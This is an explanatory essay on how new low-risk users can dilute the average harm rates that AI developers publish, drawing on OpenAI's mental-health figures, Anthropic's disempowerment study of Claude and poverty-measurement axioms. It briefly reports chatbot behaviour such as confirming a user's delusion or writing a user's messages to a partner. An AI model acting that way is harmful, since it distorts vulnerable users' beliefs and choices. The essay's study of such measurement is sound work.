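# Can adding new users make an AI system look safer? Average harm rates and the mere-addition effect

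## How adding users can lower an average harm rate

AI developers often report the harm connected with their products as an average, such as the share of weekly users whose conversations show some problem, the share of messages that show one, or, for self-driving cars, the number of crashes per million miles. If new users run into trouble less often than existing users, they lower this average and make the system look safer, even if nothing has improved for the existing users. Economists and philosophers know the same effect from measuring poverty. A country's poverty rate falls if enough well-off people move in, even if the poor remain as poor as before.

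The harm count is the number of harmed users or harmful events. The harm rate is that count divided by the total number of users, messages, or miles. Newcomers are users who appear in the later of two reporting periods but not the earlier one. In mere addition, newcomers arrive and harm to every existing user stays the same. Dilution is a fall in the harm rate caused only by newcomers whose own harm rate is below the current average.

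*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system with more users or more miles has more chances to go wrong, so its failures can accumulate while its reliability stays the same. Dividing failures by the number of users removes the effect of size, but it also means that every added user changes the result, even if nothing happens to them.

### The arithmetic of mixing

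Suppose n existing users have a harm rate of P, and m newcomers join them with a harm rate of Q. The existing users include nP harmed people and the newcomers include mQ, so the new rate is

(nP + mQ) / (n + m)

To find the change, subtract the old rate P, which is the same as (nP + mP) / (n + m). The nP terms cancel, which leaves

m(Q − P) / (n + m)

The fraction m / (n + m) is the newcomers' share of all users. The average harm rate therefore changes by that share multiplied by the difference between the newcomers' rate and the old average.

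The average harm rate falls if the newcomers' rate, Q, is below the current average, P, and rises if Q is above P. The newcomers' rate therefore doesn't have to be zero, or even low by any outside standard. A product with a very high harm rate can lower it by attracting people it harms slightly less often. The harm count changes by mQ, which is never negative, so when Q is above zero and below P, the rate falls while the number of harmed people rises.

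The overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains. Adding newcomers can therefore lower the average towards their own rate, Q, but not below it. If the newcomers are harmless, the average can approach zero, but a developer needs ten times as many users to cut it to a tenth. A start-up might manage that in a year, whereas a company with 800 million users would need eight billion, roughly the world's population.

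### An example with a billion users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provides a realistic starting rate. It estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts this at 1.2 million people, which implies 800 million weekly users. ChatGPT may not have caused their distress, so "affected" is a safer word for them than "harmed", though the arithmetic is the same either way. The new users described below are hypothetical.

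If 200 million people join with a rate of 0.05%, they add 100,000 affected users, for a total of 1.3 million out of one billion, and the overall rate falls to 0.13%. The identity gives the same drop of 0.02 percentage points, because the newcomers are a fifth of all users and their rate is 0.10 percentage points below the old one. The developer can truthfully report that its rate fell by 13%, even though the number of affected people grew by 8% and none of the original 800 million users became safer. If none of the newcomers had been affected, the count would have stayed at 1.2 million and the rate would have fallen to 0.12%.

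An intake of 200 million users is plausible. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Adam Fry of OpenAI said in an interview that ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months. Some people will have stopped using it in that time, so probably more than 200 million started. Whether such new users carry a lower risk than earlier users is a separate empirical question.

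Per-message and per-mile rates can fall in the same way, even if no new users join. If existing users send the same number of worrying messages but double their total messages, the share of worrying messages halves. Similarly, suppose a robotaxi company has 20 crashes in 10 million city miles, or 2 per million. If it adds 10 million easy motorway miles with 5 crashes, its rate falls to 1.25 per million, even though its total crashes rise to 25 and its cars are no better at driving in the city.

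### When existing users get worse

The average can fall even if the existing users become worse off. Suppose the rate among the original 800 million users rises from 0.15% to 0.16%, so that 1.28 million are affected, 80,000 more than before. If the 200 million new users have a rate of 0.03%, they add another 60,000. The total is then 1.34 million out of one billion, or 0.134%, which is about a tenth lower than the original average.

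How much worse could it get before the average showed anything? If P′ is the existing users' new rate, the full change in the average is

[n(P′ − P) + m(Q − P)] / (n + m)

and the average keeps falling as long as n(P′ − P), the extra affected people among existing users, is smaller than m(P − Q), the number by which the newcomers fall short of the old average. Here that shortfall is 200 million times 0.12%, or 240,000 people. The existing users' rate could climb all the way to 0.18%, a fifth higher than at the start, and the published figure would still be 0.15%.

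This is a close relative of Simpson's paradox, the statistical effect in which a pattern in a whole population appears, vanishes or reverses once someone splits the population into groups. It is only a relative, because the newcomers have no earlier rate to compare with. If the low-risk group was already there and merely grew, the case becomes a textbook one. Suppose some people use a chatbot privately and others through an employer, and the employers sign up 200 million more:

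| Group | Users before | Rate before | Users after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 600 million | 0.19% | 600 million | 0.20% |
| Workplace | 200 million | 0.03% | 400 million | 0.035% |
| Everyone | 800 million | 0.15% | 1 billion | 0.134% |

Both groups are worse off, yet the average has improved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of confirmed cases died in Italy than in China, even though the share was larger in China within every age group, because Italy's cases were older. The encyclopedia also notes that such a reversal cannot happen if each group makes up the same share of the total on both sides of the comparison.

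Full reversals may be uncommon. The encyclopedia reports simulations by Pavlides and Perlman that put their probability at no more than about 3%, but those simulations draw the numbers at random, which is a poor model of a product signing up one kind of customer in bulk. Dilution can occur without a reversal, as long as the newcomers have a lower harm rate than everyone else.

In a well-known case, new users lowered the average length of comments on Reddit, a discussion site. Comments seemed to grow shorter over the years, but *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) explains that the pooled data mixed people who had joined in different years, and that comments had grown longer within each year's intake. People who joined early tended to write more, as *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) notes. A similar pattern has appeared in language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026)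 examines whether training a model to be less biased on one attribute makes it more biased on others. The pooled results showed no such damage, but separating them by context revealed significant losses in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

### When a vulnerable group joins

Adding users can also raise the average rate. If the 200 million newcomers come from a higher-risk group with a rate of 0.40%, they add 800,000 affected people. The total becomes two million, and the overall rate rises from 0.15% to 0.20%. No existing user is worse off. The newcomers may not be worse off either, since many could have been in distress before they first used the chatbot, and joining only added them to the developer's statistics.

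A developer's average harm rate can rise even when it makes the system safer for existing users. If the developer cuts the existing users' rate to 0.12% in the same period, the total is 1.76 million and the average is 0.176%, up by 17%. This half of the problem seems to me less noticed. It may also be more damaging in practice, because a company that answers to the public for its average has a reason to keep vulnerable people out.

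People who leave also shift the average. *Can you Trust the Trend* retells an illustration by Vaupel and Yashin in which some released prisoners will never commit another crime and the rest always will. As the reoffenders return to prison, the reoffending rate among those still free falls, even though no individual has changed. The same could happen to a chatbot. If 10 million users with a harm rate of 3% leave for a competitor, 300,000 affected people go with them, and the rate among the remaining users drops from 0.15% to about 0.11%. The harm count falls too, so it can mislead in the same way when people leave.

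### Telling dilution from a real fall

An average harm rate can show a real fall, in which existing users are harmed less often, perhaps because the developer changed the model. It can also fall through dilution, which is a change in who is using the system. A single published average cannot distinguish the two, because it depends on the existing users' rate, the newcomers' rate and the newcomers' share of all users. Even if the share is known, infinitely many pairs of rates would give the same average.

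Here are three such pairs, all for a developer that goes from 800 million users at 0.15% to one billion at 0.13%:

| What happened | Existing users' rate | Newcomers' rate | Harm count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution only | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.3 million |
| Real fall for existing users | 0.13% | 0.13% | 1.3 million |
| Existing users got worse | 0.16% | 0.01% | 1.3 million |

The last column is the same in every row. Publishing the harm count next to the rate usefully tells readers that more people are affected than before, but it does not help with this question, because the count is only the rate multiplied by the number of users. Publishing the rate for each group, or at least for people who joined before and after some date, would help. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, recommends checks of this sort for any data on online behaviour and offers a simple test for Simpson's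 paradox. Usually only a chatbot's developer has the data to run this test.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI harms by two trends: exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur, and harm per unit of exposure. When exposure grows and harm per exposure falls, the paper labels the trend "Mitigating" and takes this to suggest that existing safeguards are working. Adding lower-risk users would produce the same pattern without any safeguards. How serious this problem is depends on how narrowly the analyst defines exposure. The paper's case study on chatbots and self-harm counts only conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Someone who joins to ask for recipes would therefore not affect the rate, though an influx of milder cases could still lower it.

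### Four views on what to measure

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about which number a developer should report. The philosopher Nicole Hassoun argues in *Another Mere Addition Paradox?* (2010) that adding a person who is not poor should never lower measured poverty. On one view, the same principle applies to AI, and adding an unharmed user should never lower measured harm. Defenders of the per-user rate reply that it gives the chance that a randomly chosen user is harmed, and that this chance is lower at 0.13% than at 0.15%. Others would keep the rate but recalculate it as if the mix of user groups had stayed fixed, so that new users don't affect the trend. Some would look first at the groups with the highest rates, since the average over all users can improve while those groups get worse.

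## The harm figures AI developers publish, and how their users change

The 0.15% rate for suicidal planning is one of several figures OpenAI published in October 2025. The company estimated how many ChatGPT users and messages show signs of three kinds of trouble, and how much an update to GPT-5, then its default model, had reduced bad responses in these cases.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
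|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Cut in undesired responses, live traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Cut in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Test score, before and after the update | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

An undesired response does not fully comply with OpenAI's written guidelines for the model. OpenAI compared the updated GPT-5 with the version released on 15 August for live traffic. The clinicians compared the updated model with GPT-4o, an older model. The test scores come from automated grading of more than 1,000 conversations in each category. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to draw out bad responses.

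### What the figures are shares of

The user shares are percentages of everyone who used ChatGPT in a given week, so someone with one worrying conversation counts the same as someone with twenty. The message shares are percentages of all messages, so a person who mentions suicide once and then sends fifty messages about homework contributes one worrying message out of 51. For suicide, the user share includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the message share also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Dividing one share by the other therefore doesn't give the number of such messages each affected person sends.

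A weekly share also doesn't determine how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly total is 1.2 million, but if most of them recover and others take their place, it could be many times larger.

The cuts in undesired responses have a much narrower denominator, at least for psychosis and mania, where OpenAI specifies that it looked at challenging conversations about mental health. Most new users never have such conversations, so they aren't counted in it. However, for live traffic OpenAI gives only the size of each cut, not the starting rate. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both cuts of 65%, but they would leave very different numbers of distressed people with a bad answer.

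None of these figures measures harm caused by the model. People have mental health crises without chatbots. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cites estimates from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, a US charity, that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. Even if a chatbot always responded perfectly, some share of its users would still be in distress, and that share might rise because more of them trusted it enough to talk. Developers have more control over undesired responses, but a poor response may do no damage and an approved one may not help. The clinicians who rated OpenAI's responses agreed with each other about which were undesired 71% to 77% of the time.

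OpenAI itself warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can greatly affect the results. It expects that its estimates "may change materially" as it refines its definitions and methods and as its users' behaviour changes, and says future measurements may not be comparable with these.

### How the press turned shares into counts

Journalists quickly multiplied the shares of affected users by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Platformer calculated totals of 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with a potentially unhealthy attachment and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. It observed that these counts are disturbingly large even though the percentages look low.

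Adding the groups together is less reliable, because OpenAI noted that some users show more than one kind of sign. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* gave a total of nearly three million people, or 0.37% of 800 million, which counts those users two or three times. The true number could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the groups overlap completely, to just under three million, if they don't overlap at all.

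Futurism reported that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That is twice the number that OpenAI's 0.15% implies, and it matches the combined total for suicidal planning and emotional attachment. Adding users doesn't dilute a count, but the count's accuracy depends on the shares and user numbers used to calculate it.

### Whether OpenAI has updated its figures

A single set of shares can't show whether anything is improving. Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release new data within six months or a year, to show whether its changes had made the problems less common. More than a year later, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the three user shares again. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but contains no new estimate of how many users are in distress.

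Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024, published an opinion article in the *New York Times* the day after the figures came out. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* recounts that Adler had already called for AI companies to disclose more, while warning that they tend to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu points out that OpenAI advertises the 65–80% reduction in the subtitle of its post.

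Georgetown Law (2025) made the demand for evidence of improvement more specific by asking for measurements over time that would let the public judge whether harms are declining. It also criticized OpenAI for not describing its method in detail, not explaining why it left out problems such as substance abuse, and not committing to regular updates. In June 2026, Mills Rodrigo (2026) was still making much the same request in the title of an article, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*.

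### Anthropic's figures for Claude

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published figures that are closer to a trend. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, to adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or to act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot, or write every message that a user sends to a romantic partner. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the study mostly measures this potential, not confirmed harm.

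Sharma and colleagues report their rates per conversation. They found severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rate was about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and about 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. They calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting beliefs.

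These rates depend heavily on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations. Suppose the number of software conversations doubled, none of the extra ones had severe potential, and nothing else changed. Total conversations would rise by 40%, and the rate of severe belief distortion would fall by more than a quarter, from 0.076% to 0.054%. Claude would look safer even though its behaviour had not changed.

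Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time.

They then tested whether a change in topics could explain the increase. High-risk topics had become more common, which would raise the average by itself. But the rates had also risen within those topics, so the change in topics could not explain all of the increase.

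The researchers' check on topics does not cover changes in who the users are. Signs of vulnerability rose substantially over the period, and the researchers could not tell whether people had become more vulnerable or more willing to talk about it, or whether more vulnerable people had replaced them among those who rate their conversations. They also suggest that as models improve, fewer people click thumbs down over basic mistakes, which would raise the rate by reversing dilution. Imagine 1,000 rated conversations, of which 50 are potentially disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic mistakes. If better models halve the complaints and nothing else changes, 50 out of 750 conversations are potentially disempowering, and the rate rises from 5% to 6.7%. This could happen within each topic, so the check doesn't rule it out.

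The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models. But it took place over several months, and Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to the models alone. They also warn against applying their rates to other chatbots, partly because different models attract different people. A difference between two companies' averages can therefore reflect a difference in their users, as can a difference between two years.

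### How ChatGPT's users have changed

ChatGPT has gained enough new users that they could dilute an average harm rate. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* reports that it grew from 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 to 700 million in August and 800 million in October. OpenAI reported more than 900 million in February 2026, and CTV News reported at the end of July that the company had passed one billion active users.

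ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users by 29 September, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news report. The latest count, from 3 December, is still "over 1.2 billion", according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg. Growth may therefore have slowed in the autumn, though such round numbers could be off by tens of millions of people.

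Since OpenAI published its harm figures, ChatGPT has gained about 400 million weekly users, net of departures, so newcomers make up at least a third of the current total.

The mix of users also appears to be changing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in almost every country. In France and Czechia their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. Use per person is growing fastest in parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania, with Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbing furthest in OpenAI's rankings. This continues an older pattern. Raicu quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that, by May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

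These changes could raise or lower the harm rate. If people over 35 are less likely to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, their arrival lowers the average. But people in countries with few therapists may be more likely to turn to a chatbot in a crisis, which would raise it. OpenAI's data covers age, country and type of use, but doesn't link any of them to distress. Ages are also self-reported, and the shares are of messages rather than people, so a rise in older users' share could mean that existing older users are writing more.

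The data also leaves out accounts that organisations manage, so it would not include low-risk users who join through their employers. That group has probably been small so far. DoNews reports that ChatGPT had more than nine million paying business users in February 2026, or about 1% of its weekly users at the time.

Changes in what people do with ChatGPT could dilute the per-message rates too. Its fastest-growing use is making, analysing or finding images and other media, which now accounts for 7.8% of messages. Even if all these messages were added to existing use and none showed distress, they would lower a per-message rate by only 7.8%, for example from 0.050% to 0.046%.

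The most direct test would be to group users by when they joined and compare the groups' rates of distress or harm. Researchers have compared the length of Reddit comments this way, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for chatbot users. It is therefore not known whether ChatGPT's newcomers are at lower risk than earlier users.

### How detection errors affect the trend

OpenAI relies on a system that flags worrying conversations, and the system makes mistakes in both directions. Its recall is the share of affected users that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of unaffected users that it flags by mistake. Together they determine the figure that OpenAI can publish:

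measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

The first term covers affected users the system catches, and the second covers unaffected users it wrongly flags. When a problem is rare, the second can easily be larger. OpenAI illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test catches 99% of the people who have the disease and wrongly flags 1% of those who don't. Out of a million people, 100 have the disease and the test catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 healthy people, so about 99% of the people it flags are healthy.

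OpenAI has published neither the recall nor the false-positive rate behind its figures. If the recall were 80%, the false-positive rate 0.03% and the true rate of suicidal planning 0.15%, the system would correctly flag 0.12% of users and wrongly flag another 0.03%. The measured rate would also be 0.15%, because the system would miss about as many users as it wrongly flagged.

Now suppose 400 million newcomers join the original 800 million, and many of them write in languages the system handles less well. Its recall for newcomers is 40%, while its false-positive rate stays at 0.03%. The table compares this case with one in which the system works equally well for everyone.

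| Newcomers' true rate | Recall for newcomers | True average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 80% | 0.150% | 0.150% |
| 0.15% | 40% | 0.150% | 0.130% |
| 0.10% | 80% | 0.133% | 0.137% |
| 0.10% | 40% | 0.133% | 0.123% |

When newcomers have the same true rate as everyone else, weaker recall alone makes the measured average fall by 13%. When newcomers really do have a lower rate, weaker recall exaggerates the fall, so the true average drops by 11% but the measured average drops by 18%. The people missing from the measured average are those the system fails to detect, and the chatbot's safeguards may also fail to help them. These recall figures are invented, and OpenAI's recall in other languages may be better. But much of ChatGPT's growth is outside the countries that adopted it first, so recall by language matters to any trend that OpenAI publishes.

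False positives work differently. Rearranging the formula gives

measured rate = false-positive rate + (recall − false-positive rate) × true rate

so the measured rate can never fall below the false-positive rate, as long as the system flags affected users more often than unaffected ones. With a false-positive rate of 0.03%, a product with 800 million users would report 240,000 affected people even if there were none. This floor also makes real progress look smaller. If the true rate halved from 0.15% to 0.075%, the measured rate would fall from 0.15% to 0.09%, a drop of 40% instead of 50%. It limits dilution in the same way, because even completely unaffected newcomers bring a measured rate of 0.03% with them.

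The measured rate may also depend on how much people write. Suppose one ordinary message in 100,000 sets off a false alarm, and one alarm is enough to count someone as affected. A person who sends 30 messages a week has about a 0.03% chance of being wrongly counted that week, compared with about 0.003% for a person who sends three. Real distress is also less likely to be detected in people who write less. If newcomers write less than established users, their measured rate could be lower even if they are just as distressed.

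Finally, developers improve their detection systems. If OpenAI raised its recall from 80% to 90% and nothing else changed, its measured rate would rise by 10%, from 0.15% to 0.165%. ChatGPT would look less safe only because OpenAI had become better at finding people in trouble. This is a good reason for OpenAI's warning about comparing its figures over time.

Sharma and colleagues disclose more about their errors. Their initial screening keeps almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of the problems they were looking for, and more than 95% of the ratings themselves fall within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a "severe" rating counts as accurate even if a human would have chosen "moderate". That is a loose standard for a category that makes up less than 0.1% of conversations. They did use the same classifiers throughout their historical analysis,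 so a change of classifier can't explain the increase they found.

### Whether any published fall was dilution

Nobody has shown that a published fall in a chatbot's harm rate was caused by dilution, and there are few published falls to examine. OpenAI has published its user shares only once, and Anthropic's historical figures went up.

OpenAI reported cutting undesired responses by 65% to 80%, and new users are a poor explanation for the drop. ChatGPT grew from 700 million to 800 million weekly users between August and October 2025, so newcomers made up about an eighth of the total. Dilution alone could have cut the rate by 65% only if newcomers had supplied 65% of the relevant conversations and ChatGPT had responded well in every one of them. Scores also improved on OpenAI's tests that use a fixed set of conversations, which new users cannot affect. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab also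 found that the new model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. The improvement therefore looks real, although its exact size depends on OpenAI's definition of a good response.

The 65% improvement may have more than offset ChatGPT's growth. Suppose that the share of users in distress and the number of messages each of them sends have stayed the same since August 2025, and that later models have kept the improvement. With 1.2 billion users instead of 700 million, the number of undesired responses would be about 60% of what it was in August 2025.

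New users could have lowered the share of users in distress, but this has not been tested. If the 400 million people who have joined since October 2025 had no signs of suicidal planning, and nobody had left, the true rate would have fallen from 0.15% to 0.10%. Newcomers alone could therefore explain a new figure in that range. A figure well below 0.10% would need some other explanation, such as a real improvement, the departure of high-risk users or a change in how OpenAI detects them.

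## The view that safe newcomers must not lower measured harm

Suppose newcomers alone brought ChatGPT's rate of suicidal planning down from 0.15% to 0.10%. ChatGPT would have 400 million more users, none of them in distress, and the same 1.2 million people would still be in distress. On one view, this change does not reduce harm, so a measure of harm should not fall.

Hassoun defends this view for poverty and doesn't discuss AI, but poverty statistics involve the same choice of denominator. The first target of the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals was to halve, between 1990 and 2015, the proportion of people living on less than a dollar a day. Population growth makes such a target easier to meet. If the proportion halves while the population grows by a quarter, the number of poor people falls by only 37.5%.

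### Hassoun's argument

Under the no-mere-addition axiom, measured poverty must not fall when the only change to a population is that someone who isn't poor joins it. If M(X) is the measured poverty of population X, and r is a person who isn't poor, then

M(X + r) ≥ M(X)

The axiom covers only cases where nothing else changes. A rich newcomer might give money to poor people or hire them, and if their incomes rise, measured poverty may fall.

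The argument starts from the economist Amartya Sen's remark that "poverty is a characteristic of the poor". Sen concluded that measured poverty must rise when poor people lose income, however much the rich gain. Hassoun also argues that if poverty is a feature of the poor, adding a rich person cannot reduce it, because every poor person remains exactly as they were.

Someone could accept Sen's point and still reject this further step, because Sen was writing about rich people's incomes, not their number. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022) point out in *Generalized Poverty-gap Orderings* that almost all existing measures ignore a change in a rich person's income, but most fall when a rich person arrives. Under such measures, poverty stays the same when a millionaire becomes a billionaire but falls when a second millionaire moves in. If the first change is irrelevant to poverty, it is hard to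 see why the second should matter. Defenders of rates reply that the newcomer makes one less likely to meet a poor person, an idea known as the likelihood principle.

Hassoun imagines two populations of 100 poor people each. A hundred rich people then join the second population, and its poverty rate drops to 50%. She hopes no one will think that poverty has decreased there. But *Population Growth and Poverty Measurement* (Chakravarty, Kanbur and Mukherjee, 2002) reports that economists tend to say poverty has gone down when the share of poor people falls, even if their number rises. People who work directly with the poor tend to disagree, since they see more people in the soup kitchens. Sterck proposes a measure called "average poorness" and reports from a survey experiment that it is consistent with how most experts and members of the public think about poverty. That is some evidence for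 averages, though people can like a measure in general and still dislike what it implies about rich newcomers.

Hassoun explains the opposing intuition by arguing that how poor a population is differs from how much poverty it contains. Swaziland might be poorer than China, because a larger proportion of its people are poor, and still contain less poverty. A proportion can also indicate how easily a population could relieve its own poverty. Her later article, *An Aspect of Variable Population Poverty Comparisons* (2014), keeps the axiom but concludes only that the main indices need further justification before anyone uses them to monitor poverty or set targets.

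Another objection draws on the political scientist David Miller, who thinks that everyone's relative position matters when deciding whom to help. If the amount of poverty also depends on relative position, newcomers could change it. Miller cites an experiment in which people divided money between two students, one of whom needed extra for textbooks. Most gave that student enough for the books and split the rest equally. In another experiment, most people choosing rules of pay wanted to maximise income above a guaranteed minimum. Hassoun replies that these results show concern for need, and give no reason to think that poverty falls when people without unmet needs arrive. The objection also seems to get the direction of the effect wrong, because if being near the bottom makes people worse off, adding people above them should increase poverty, which the axiom allows.

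Applied to AI, the axiom requires that adding an unharmed user not lower measured harm. Hassoun's main premise applies well here. If a chatbot encourages someone's delusion, that person is no better off because other people ask it for recipes. But her distinction between Swaziland and China applies too. A chatbot with 10,000 users may be more dangerous to use than ChatGPT and still do much less harm in total. The axiom doesn't settle whether a safety report should describe how dangerous a chatbot is to use or how much harm it does in total.

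### Weaker and stronger versions

In 1983 the economists Kundu and Smith proposed nearly the opposite axiom, non-poverty growth, under which adding a non-poor person lowers poverty. Paxton (2003), in *A poverty outreach index and its application to microfinance*, and the economist S. Subramanian went further than Hassoun in the opposite direction from Kundu and Smith. The table follows Hassoun's account of these axioms.

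| Axiom | If a non-poor person joins | If a non-poor person's income changes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-poverty growth (Kundu and Smith) | Poverty falls | No requirement |
| No mere addition (Hassoun) | Poverty does not fall | No requirement |
| Population focus (Paxton) | Poverty stays the same | No requirement |
| Strong focus (Subramanian) | Poverty stays the same | Poverty stays the same |

Paxton's own name for population focus is non-poverty invariance. Bossert and colleagues adopt a similar requirement, which they call extended focus.

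Hassoun's version allows measured poverty to rise when a non-poor person joins. One possible reason she mentions is that poverty may partly be a matter of vulnerability, and someone just above the poverty line could easily fall below it. The AI equivalent would be ten million teenagers joining a chatbot that hasn't harmed any of them yet. If a measure included the risk to them, Hassoun's axiom would allow it to rise, but population focus would not.

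Her axiom is weak enough that some useless measures satisfy it. For example, the total number of users never falls when someone joins, but it doesn't measure harm. So the axiom can rule measures out, but choosing among the rest takes further argument.

### How it differs from Parfit's paradox

The axiom's name recalls the philosopher Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, which is a different problem. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses "mere addition" for the existence of extra people who have lives worth living, affect no one else and whose existence involves no social injustice. The paradox compares three possible populations. The numbers here are only illustrative:

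| Population | First ten billion people | Second ten billion people |
|---|---|---|
| A | Quality of life 100 | Do not exist |
| A+ | Quality of life 100 | Quality of life 50 |
| B | Quality of life 80 | Quality of life 80 |

Most people would say that A+ is not worse than A, because the extra people have good lives and their existence is bad for no one. They would also say that B is better than A+, because the worse-off half gains 30 while the better-off half loses only 20. But many also believe that B is worse than A, because everyone in B is worse off than everyone in A. These three beliefs contradict each other. Parfit (1986) compares the problem to height in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*. If Ben is not taller than Anna, and Carl is shorter than Ben, then Carl cannot be taller than Anna.

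Parfit asks which population is better overall, whereas Hassoun asks how much poverty a population contains. Parfit's newcomers are worse off than the existing people, so they lower the average quality of life and make the world look worse. Hassoun's newcomers make it look better because they are better off than the poor and so lower average poverty. Her axiom doesn't lead to a contradiction by itself, but it conflicts with other axioms that many economists accept.

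One can also accept her axiom and still welcome the newcomers. Bossert and colleagues agree that adding a well-off person improves a population's overall welfare, but point out that a rise in welfare is not the same as a fall in poverty. Similarly, 400 million new users might benefit greatly from ChatGPT. That would be a good reason to report the benefits, but it would not reduce the harm to anyone else.

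Even so, the two problems are related. *Variable Populations and the Measurement of Poverty and Inequality* finds "a certain commonality of outcomes" between Parfit's search for a theory of wellbeing and economists' search for a measure of poverty. Both searches raise doubts about averages. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average welfare. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) observes that this blocks Parfit's paradox at its first step, because A+ has a lower average than A. Parfit rejects this solution because, if what matters is the average over all lives ever lived, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd.

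### How the standard indices break the axiom

The best-known poverty indices start from each person's gap, which is how far their income falls below the poverty line, as a fraction of the line. If the line is four units, someone with an income of one unit has a gap of 0.75 and someone with an income of three has a gap of 0.25. Everyone at or above the line has a gap of zero.

The headcount index is simply the share of people who are poor. Sen's index multiplies this share by the average gap among the poor, and then increases the result if their gaps are unequal. The Sen-Shorrocks-Thon index is similar, but it measures inequality in gaps across the whole population, including the zeros. The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke index raises each gap x to a power a, adds up the results and divides by the number of people, n:

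(x₁ᵃ + x₂ᵃ + … + xₙᵃ) / n

With a = 0 this is the headcount index, and with a = 1 it is the average gap. With a = 2, larger gaps get extra weight, so a gap of 0.75 counts nine times as much as a gap of 0.25, though it is three times as large.

Hassoun tests these indices on four small populations, with a poverty line of four units. Population A has two people with one unit each and four people who aren't poor. In population B, one of those four has dropped to three units and become poor. Populations C and D are the same as A and B, except that each has two more people who aren't poor.

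| Population | People | Poor people | Sen-Shorrocks-Thon | Foster-Greer-Thorbecke (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0.4166 | 0.1875 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.4652 | 0.1979 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 0.3281 | 0.1406 |
| D | 8 | 3 | 0.3710 | 0.1484 |

From A to B, both indices rise, as they should. From A to D, the same person becomes poor and nobody escapes poverty, yet both indices fall. The last index drops by about a fifth, from 0.1875 to 0.1484, only because two people who aren't poor have joined.

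A single newcomer would have been enough to make this index fall. The headcount index, by contrast, rises from 33% in A to 37.5% in D, and it would take four newcomers to bring it below its starting point. Squaring the gaps makes a mild case of poverty count for very little, so fewer newcomers are needed to offset it. If an AI developer weighted its harm rate by severity, the rate would likewise respond more strongly to grave harms, but a modest number of newcomers could hide an increase in mild ones.

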